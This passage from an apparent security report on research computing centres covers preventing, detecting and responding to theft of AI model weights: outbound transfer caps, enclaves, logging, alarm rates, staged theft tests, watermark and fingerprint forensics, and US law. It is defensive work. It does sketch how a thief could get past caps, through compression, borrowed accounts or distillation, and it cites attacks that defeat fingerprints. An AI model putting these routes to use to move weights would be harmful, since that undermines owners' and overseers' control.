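A cap on each project's outgoing data is the cheapest limit. It runs automatically, applies to everyone equally and doesn't require staff to look at anyone's work. But it does little to protect small files. Many researchers fine-tune a public model by training only an adapter, a small add-on that holds all the changes. The blog post on text compression puts adapters at 10 MB to 200 MB, so even the largest would leave in about 15 minutes at 20 GB a day. A training recipe would leave at once. Someone with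 stolen logins for ten projects could also use all ten allowances.

Approval suits researchers who only occasionally need to move a lot of data. If central staff approved 2,000 transfers a month at five minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. They would also know very little about what each project normally sends. A second member of the project could better judge whether a transfer is unusual, and would need only a minute.

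Anthropic uses a similar rule for its weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. A research system should likewise require the approver to log in separately, so that an intruder who has taken over one account can't approve their own request. Two dishonest colleagues could still work together, and approvers who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

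Human review works for tables and short texts. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 0.7 MB of plain text in an eight-hour day, so requiring review also strictly limits how much data can leave. Reading a file the size of the student's model would take roughly 20,000 working days, so a centre that accepts model files for review is relying on the researcher's description of them.

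Keeping the weights in an enclave permanently gives the strongest protection and removes the need to distinguish legitimate downloads from theft. It also seriously hampers research, because other groups can't examine the model on their own machines and the project depends on the provider to keep hosting it after the grant ends. Outside researchers can check the results inside the enclave, but they have to apply for access and probably wait months. This restriction makes sense for a model that its owner could never release anyway.

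### A policy for the open zone

Most models in the open zone will become public, so the policy should leave normal work alone and slow down unusual transfers. When a project starts, its leader could register one or two home destinations, such as the university's transfer server, where members could send files at full speed. Transfers to anywhere else would count towards a cap of 20 GB a day for the whole project, and unused allowance wouldn't carry over.

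A second project member would have to confirm the destination and amount of any transfer above the cap. The group with 5 TB of climate data could send it to a colleague at another university after one confirmation. Adding a new home destination would also require a second person, followed by a day's wait to give the project leader time to see the notice and object to the change.

The centre would also have to restrict the other routes out of the system. It could limit each user's transfers through the login nodes to 1 GB a day, which is plenty for scripts and charts. Relays could let compute nodes download software from approved sites but send almost nothing back.

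The cap needs to cover every project, not only those with valuable models, because a thief can take a model out through somebody else's project. The intruder in the earlier example downloaded the neighbours' 70-billion-parameter model from the student's account, so a cap on the neighbours alone would not have applied. With a cap on every project, the same download to a new destination would take seven days instead of two minutes, or ten and a half hours if he compressed the files first. To compress them, he would also have to run a large job on the student's allocation.

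A dishonest student could still send stolen files to her own university at full speed, so closing folders to other projects matters more than the cap. The policy also does very little to protect small models. A group that wants to keep a 7-billion-parameter model private for years should apply to use the secure zone.

Some centres may decide that even this much control isn't worth the complaints. They could begin by recording transfers to new destinations without blocking any, then use the records to set a cap that few legitimate projects would reach.

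### A policy for the secure zone

Unlike the open zone, the secure zone should let nothing leave unless someone has allowed it. It would need its own transfer node, with no route to the open zone's Science DMZ. Researchers could bring in data and software after a check, but a reviewer would have to approve outgoing files.

The hospital group's checkpoints stay in the enclave, as before. Summary tables, short texts and the numbers behind charts can leave after review, up to 1 MB a day. That is slightly more than one person can read in a day, but tables of figures usually take less time than prose. Sending numbers instead of finished images makes it harder to hide data in a file. Even if the reviewer missed everything, smuggling out the group's 9-billion-parameter model would take about three years after sixteenfold compression.

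The cap protects the patients' records much less. A megabyte holds more than 300 pages of doctors' notes, so one day's leak could expose dozens of people. The reviewer is the main protection for these records and should know what identifiable medical text looks like. The group could also refuse to release any table cell that describes only a few patients.

If the hospital later wants to use the model in its own secure system, it will need an exception. One person from the hospital and one from the provider should approve the destination, and the group should encrypt the files with a key it sends separately. The provider can then raise the cap for that transfer only.

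Once a company has lent the laboratory an unreleased model, the weights never need to leave the laboratory's system. When the loan ends, the laboratory can delete its copy because the company still has the original. Any outgoing transfer of the model files is therefore improper, and nobody has to judge whether it looks normal.

The laboratory should put the weights on a server that sends only text to the rest of the enclave, and cap the amount of data that can pass over both that connection and the enclave's connection to the outside. Brown and colleagues recommend internal limits of this kind. An intruder on a scientist's machine would then have to get the weights through the internal connection, which has the tighter cap.

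How low the limit on outgoing data can be set depends on what the scientists do. Suppose 200 people use a 1-trillion-parameter model that can be compressed sixteenfold to 125 GB.

| Use of the model | Text leaving the server each day | Time to take 125 GB if the cap equals normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, 10 pages per person | 6 MB | 57 years |
| AI agents | 7 GB | 18 days |
| AI agents, with text compressed to 10% | 0.7 GB | 6 months |

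The page count comes from Brown and colleagues. The figure for agents scales up the blog post's rough estimate of 0.7 GB a day for a team of about 20 AI safety researchers, so the laboratory should measure its own traffic before relying on it. A real cap would also need to allow for busy days. If the cap were ten times normal use, a theft would still take more than five years on a system used for questions and answers, but less than two days on one with uncompressed agent traffic.

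For ordinary questions, the laboratory needs only a byte counter and a low cap. If its scientists use agents, it should also compress the text and check random answers against a trusted copy of the model. It would still need query limits, because none of these caps would prevent someone from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

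## Detecting a theft, responding and proving it

A cap on outgoing data gives a centre time to stop a theft, but that time is useful only if someone notices. Suppose a centre has a 30% chance of noticing a theft on any given day. If the thief needs seven days to move the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, the centre has a 92% chance of noticing before he finishes. If he compresses the weights and needs only ten and a half hours, the centre's chance falls to 14%.

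### Which records to keep

Noticing depends on records that most centres keep only in part.

| Record | What it should include | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, network address, time, method | Whose credentials the intruder used, and from where |
| File reads | Account, file, number of bytes, machine | Whether someone opened a checkpoint, and how much of it they read |
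| Job histories | Project, nodes, start and end times | Whether a job had a reason to read the file |
| Transfers | Account, amount, destination | Whether enough data left to hold the model |
| Changes of privilege | Account, new rights, time | Whether the intruder could have altered the other records |

In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the logging requirements for federal agencies. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) tells agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and to synchronise system clocks. It also covers systems that others run on an agency's behalf, so it probably applies to the national laboratories' unclassified machines. National security systems are exempt. A university centre that runs its own machine with a federal grant probably falls outside the rules but could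 still adopt them.

One year of logs is not enough to investigate a patient intruder. The group that broke into the medical research university stayed for 26 months, so a centre that kept logs for a year would have lost the record of the break-in long before anyone looked for it. Keeping transfer records for longer takes very little storage. At 500 bytes each, records of 10,000 transfers a day add up to about 5.5 GB in three years, less than half the size of the graduate student's model.

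File reads are much harder to record. A busy file system might open 100,000 files a second, and at 200 bytes per record that makes 1.7 TB of logs a day. The draft supercomputer overlay by Guo and colleagues puts the most detailed logging in the management zone, less in the access zone, and the least in storage and computing. This order makes sense for break-ins, because whoever controls the management zone controls the machine. It works less well for model theft, because only the storage records show whether anyone read a checkpoint. A centre can solve most of this problem by recording every read of its protected checkpoints and very little about other files.

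Logs should go straight to a separate server, because an intruder with root access to a node can delete the logs stored on it. He can also make his file reads appear under another user's name, so investigators should compare the logs with the router's count of outgoing data.

Under the previous federal logging rules, 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline, partly because they lacked staff, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA has since published guidance on the rules that replaced them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* says the guidance's central test is whether an agency can use its logs to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. A small centre could start with that test and drop any record that fails it.

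### Too many false alarms

Suppose a system handles 10,000 transfers a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If one theft occurs a year and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it, about one alarm in 40,000 is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 6,100 hours a year, or three to four full-time jobs, and most people would stop reading the alarms carefully within a week.

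Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave 3,650 false alarms. Watching fewer events is usually easier. The daily numbers below are assumptions, and the error rate stays at 1%.

| What the centre watches | Events a day | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transfers | 10,000 | 36,500 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Transfers to new destinations | 200 | 730 | 1 in 800 |
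| Reads of 20 protected checkpoints | 20 | 73 | 1 in 80 |

Seventy-three alarms a year is one every five days, so someone could phone the researcher each time. Monitoring file reads also gives an earlier warning. In the hypothetical theft of the neighbours' model, the alarm would come when the student's account opened the checkpoint, before any data had left the system.

For a few files, a fixed rule works better than a statistical detector. An account from another project has no reason to open a protected checkpoint, and the company's weights never need to leave the laboratory, so a single instance of either is enough to act on. A centre can also plant a decoy checkpoint that no job uses. Any access to it, except by a backup program, is worth investigating.

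Theft by project members is harder to detect because they read their own checkpoints every day. Job histories help identify unusual reads. A training job normally reads a checkpoint when it starts. It is unusual for someone to read the whole file from a login node, or for a job to read a checkpoint and write a much smaller copy of it.

The centre could also raise an alarm only when it sees two signs together, such as an unusual read and a new destination. If each occurs by chance in 1% of transfers and they are independent, false alarms fall to one a day. But if the detector catches each sign 90% of the time, it catches only 81% of thefts. Honest researchers also tend to produce several signs at once, for example in the week before a conference deadline.

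Monitoring only the items on a list leaves everything else unprotected, including training recipes and any valuable model whose owners never told the centre about it.

### Staging a theft

A centre can test its alarms by staging the theft of a harmless file. A freely downloadable model with 70 billion parameters is a good choice because it has the size and format of a confidential checkpoint. Staff add a small file with a unique marker and put both in a protected folder. The centre's management authorises the test in writing, and one person on duty knows about it, so that nobody reports it to the police as a real theft.

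A tester with an ordinary account in another project then tries to read the model and send it to a machine that the centre owns. The centre should measure:

- whether file permissions stopped the read
- how long it took for an alarm to sound, for a person to read it and for that person to cut access
- how many gigabytes had left by then
- whether an investigator who knew nothing about the test could reconstruct it from the logs

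Suppose staff cut off access an hour after a theft begins. With no cap on outbound transfers, all 140 GB would have left in the first two minutes. A cap of 20 GB a day, spread evenly over the day, would have kept the loss below 1 GB. But some caps limit only the daily total, so the first 20 GB can leave at full speed, and a compressed copy of 8.75 GB would be gone in seven seconds. Many centres may not know which kind of cap they have until they test it.

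A pass shows that the controls worked against one route on one day. It is little evidence that they would work against an intruder with root access or one who takes a small amount each week. Even ten passes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that misses a quarter of such thefts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. A failure is more useful because it identifies something to fix. After each test, staff should search for the marker and delete every copy, which also tests whether they can find them all.

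### What to do after an alarm

Staff should first stop data from leaving, because data that has left can't be brought back. They block the destination, suspend the account, end its open sessions and revoke its keys or certificates. They also cancel its running and queued jobs, since a job can go on copying files after its owner has lost access. This may warn the intruder and deprive investigators of a chance to watch him, but it is usually the better choice when a model could be stolen.

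**Preserving the records.** Some security controls also destroy evidence. The cleaning script wipes a node's memory after each job, and scratch storage deletes old files automatically. Staff need to pause both processes for the affected project and take its nodes out of service without restarting them. They should then copy the logs to a machine the intruder couldn't reach and record a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

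Copying all the storage is rarely possible. At 5 GB per second, copying 10 petabytes would take 23 days. Guo and colleagues warn that full forensic copies may not be feasible on supercomputers. Staff can preserve the login and data transfer nodes in full. For the rest, they can save the list of files with their owners, sizes and dates.

An intruder with access to a model may not have read it, or may have read it without taking a copy. In its first report, the centre should specify whether the evidence shows that the intruder could read the model, did read it, or took a copy.

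| Evidence | What the centre can say |
|---|---|
| The stolen login had permission to read the checkpoint | Access was possible |
| Read records show that the account opened it | Confirmed access |
| The account read all the weights, and enough data then left to hold a compressed copy | Probable copying |
| A copy with the owner's mark turns up elsewhere | Confirmed copying |

A centre's statement that it found no evidence of copying is reassuring only if its records would have shown copying. A centre with no records of file reads should say that it doesn't know whether anything was copied.

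**Telling the people affected.** The centre should tell the project's members the same day, because only they know what the files contain and when they planned to publish. It should tell the owner of the data or model next. Under American health-privacy rules, a hospital has at most 60 days after discovering a breach of patient records to notify the patients. The rules don't mention model weights, but a hospital whose model has memorised doctors' notes would be wise to assume they apply. The centre also has to tell its funder. OMB's memorandum requires federal agencies to give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

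**Resetting credentials elsewhere.** A stolen key may also work at other sites, so the centre should warn every linked site immediately, even before it is sure how the intruder got in. The user then has to clean her laptop, because a malicious package left on it could steal her new key too. Once the laptop is clean, she replaces her keys at each centre, her university password and any access tokens for outside services.

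### After a model has been copied

Nobody can get a copied model back. A court can order the thief to delete the copy, but it can't check every disk the thief might have used, and deleting the original hurts only the owner. The owner can still reduce what the copy is worth or how much harm it does.

The obvious response for the graduate student's group is to publish early. Posting a draft paper establishes that the idea was theirs, and releasing the weights removes the thief's advantage. A group that wants a patent should apply before publishing, because many countries refuse to patent work that has already been published.

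Publishing would make things worse for the hospital, which should instead warn patients about what the model might reveal and to whom. If the training data contained passwords or access keys, their owners should replace them. A group whose malware detection model was stolen should tell the model's users and train a replacement.

The company should tell the government what the stolen model can do and assume that the thief will remove the model's safeguards. It can also ask model-sharing sites to take down copies. Takedowns slow casual downloads, but they won't affect a state that keeps the model to itself.

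### Showing that a suspect model came from a stolen one

Months after a theft, a model may appear that behaves suspiciously like the stolen one. The owner can check it for a watermark, a mark added in advance, or compare the two models' fingerprints, traits acquired in training. Researchers also use "fingerprint" for a secret question and answer that an owner trains into a model, which we call a planted fingerprint here.

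The best evidence comes from the suspect's weights. The forensic watermark that Brown and colleagues tested holds 128 bits, so two different marks are extremely unlikely to match by chance. After the marked model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole mark. This was a mild test, because a thief repairing a heavily compressed copy might train it on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many.

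An owner who never added a mark can still compare the model's weights with a suspect's. The numbers inside each layer of a neural network have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them, adjust the connections to match, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate the odds of a coincidental match. They compare the suspect with the owner's model and with many shuffled copies of it. If the suspect began as a copy, it matches the original order far better than the shuffled ones. An unrelated suspect has no reason to favor the original order, so with 999 shuffled copies, the original will match best only one time in 1,000.

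Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original. This version fails if a thief disguises the weights. A second version is much harder to evade but doesn't give exact odds. Neither detects distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights. Unless the suspect's weights are public, the owner will also need a court order or a company's cooperation to get them.

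If the suspect model is available only as a service, the owner can test only its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the owner's model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. The test puts 40 such questions to the suspect and counts the matching mistakes. With the threshold set to accuse 1% of unrelated models, it identified 87.8% of related ones. The best older method identified 19.4%, but this rose to 81.6% when both models received prompts in the same format. Much of the improvement therefore comes from handling different formats.

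A 1% error rate is low enough for checking one suspect model but too high for searching through many. An owner who tested 1,000 public models to find one copy would wrongly flag about ten others, and each flagged model would have only an 8% chance of being the copy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models altered to avoid detection, and they warn against using a match as the sole basis for enforcement.

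Research groups have particular reason for caution because many of them train on the same public data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models gave the highest probability after 250 prompts. Models that shared training data but no weights had an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base and 0.22 for unrelated ones. The two higher figures are each based on only three pairs, and the gap nearly disappears after a correction for shared vocabulary. Even so, two groups that independently trained on the same text could produce models that look as closely related as a stolen model and the original.

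Finding the exact parent is harder still. Wu and colleagues ranked it first in one of five cases and second in the other four. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) found the documented parent in all 22 cases by measuring how a model's answer probabilities shift when a question is reworded. But they too had more trouble separating close relatives, and their method would not work on a service that hides its probabilities.

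**Planted fingerprints.** A secret question and answer planted in a model is easy to check, but ordinary fine-tuning can erase it. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two passes of further training completely removed one earlier type of fingerprint, and *EverTracer* (2025) found detection rates close to 0% in a similar test. Both papers introduce replacements that lasted better in their designers' own tests. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes another fingerprint, which researchers detected in all 57 tests on marked models. They checked for false accusations on only three unmarked models and found none, but a method that wrongly accused 60% of innocent models would still pass that check 6% of the time.

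Deliberate evasion is a much bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that defeated eight of ten query-based fingerprints every time.

A fingerprint match shows where a model came from, but not that someone stole it. Once the student's weights are public, anyone may build on them, and a fingerprint can't distinguish a thief from someone who downloaded them early. Giving each copy a separate watermark makes it possible to tell the two apart. Before lending its model to the laboratory, the company should mark that copy differently from those on its own servers, so that both sides can tell which copy leaked.

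### What the law requires of an owner

Three main federal laws apply to these thefts. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes: theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15. For espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of espionage in January 2026, but in August the judge acquitted him of that crime for lack of proof that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue for damages and ask a court to stop a thief from using what he took. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes breaking into a computer, whether or not the information on it was secret.

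A model counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't have it. The measures needn't be perfect, but courts look for things like restricted access, confidentiality agreements and clear labels. The neighbours in the hypothetical theft had left their folder open to every user since May, so the thief's lawyer would say that they hadn't tried to keep the model secret. The neighbours could reply that the centre's terms forbade users from taking each other's files. They would have a much stronger case with a closed folder, a list of who had access and a signed confidentiality agreement from everyone on it. Students need particular attention because, unlike employees, they may never have signed a confidentiality agreement.

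A folder left open to every user also weakens a computer intrusion case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Misusing information they were allowed to reach isn't enough. An intruder with a stolen key clearly has no authorisation, but a dishonest user who finds an open folder can argue that he was allowed to open it.

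Imitating a model through queries is harder to challenge. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, so the owner would probably have to base a claim on a breach of the terms of use or on the imitator's use of false accounts.

**Planned publication.** A group can have a trade secret in work that it intends to publish, but the secret ends on the day of publication. A theft before that date can still be illegal, but the owner can claim a smaller loss, which may be only the value of the thief's head start. The student's group would struggle to show even that, since it planned to give the model away two weeks later. Its strongest claim would be over the intrusion. The neighbours, who meant to license their model, could claim the lost income.

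The hospital keeps its weights private to protect patients and may never have planned to earn anything from them, so privacy and intrusion laws probably suit it better than trade-secret law. The company has the strongest claim, but a laboratory that doesn't protect the weights properly could damage that claim as well as lose the model. Publishing early after a theft gives up whatever secrecy remains, so an owner who might sue should talk to a lawyer before publishing.

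None of these laws helps much against a thief who stays in a country that won't extradite him. Sanctions can still cut his company off from American customers and banks.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

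Such a rule would cover few research models. At the processor speed and price used earlier, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $208 million. The company's $500 million model would have exceeded the threshold, while the student's was about 15,000 times below it.

Export controls can still apply to weights now that that rule has ended. Older controls on military and nuclear technology can cover a model that contains restricted technical information, whatever it cost to train. The Commerce Department can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without writing a general rule. A laboratory should therefore check which controls currently apply to each model before it sends weights abroad or gives a foreign colleague access. If a thief breaches export controls, prosecutors can bring another charge, for which they don't have to prove that the weights were a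 trade secret.
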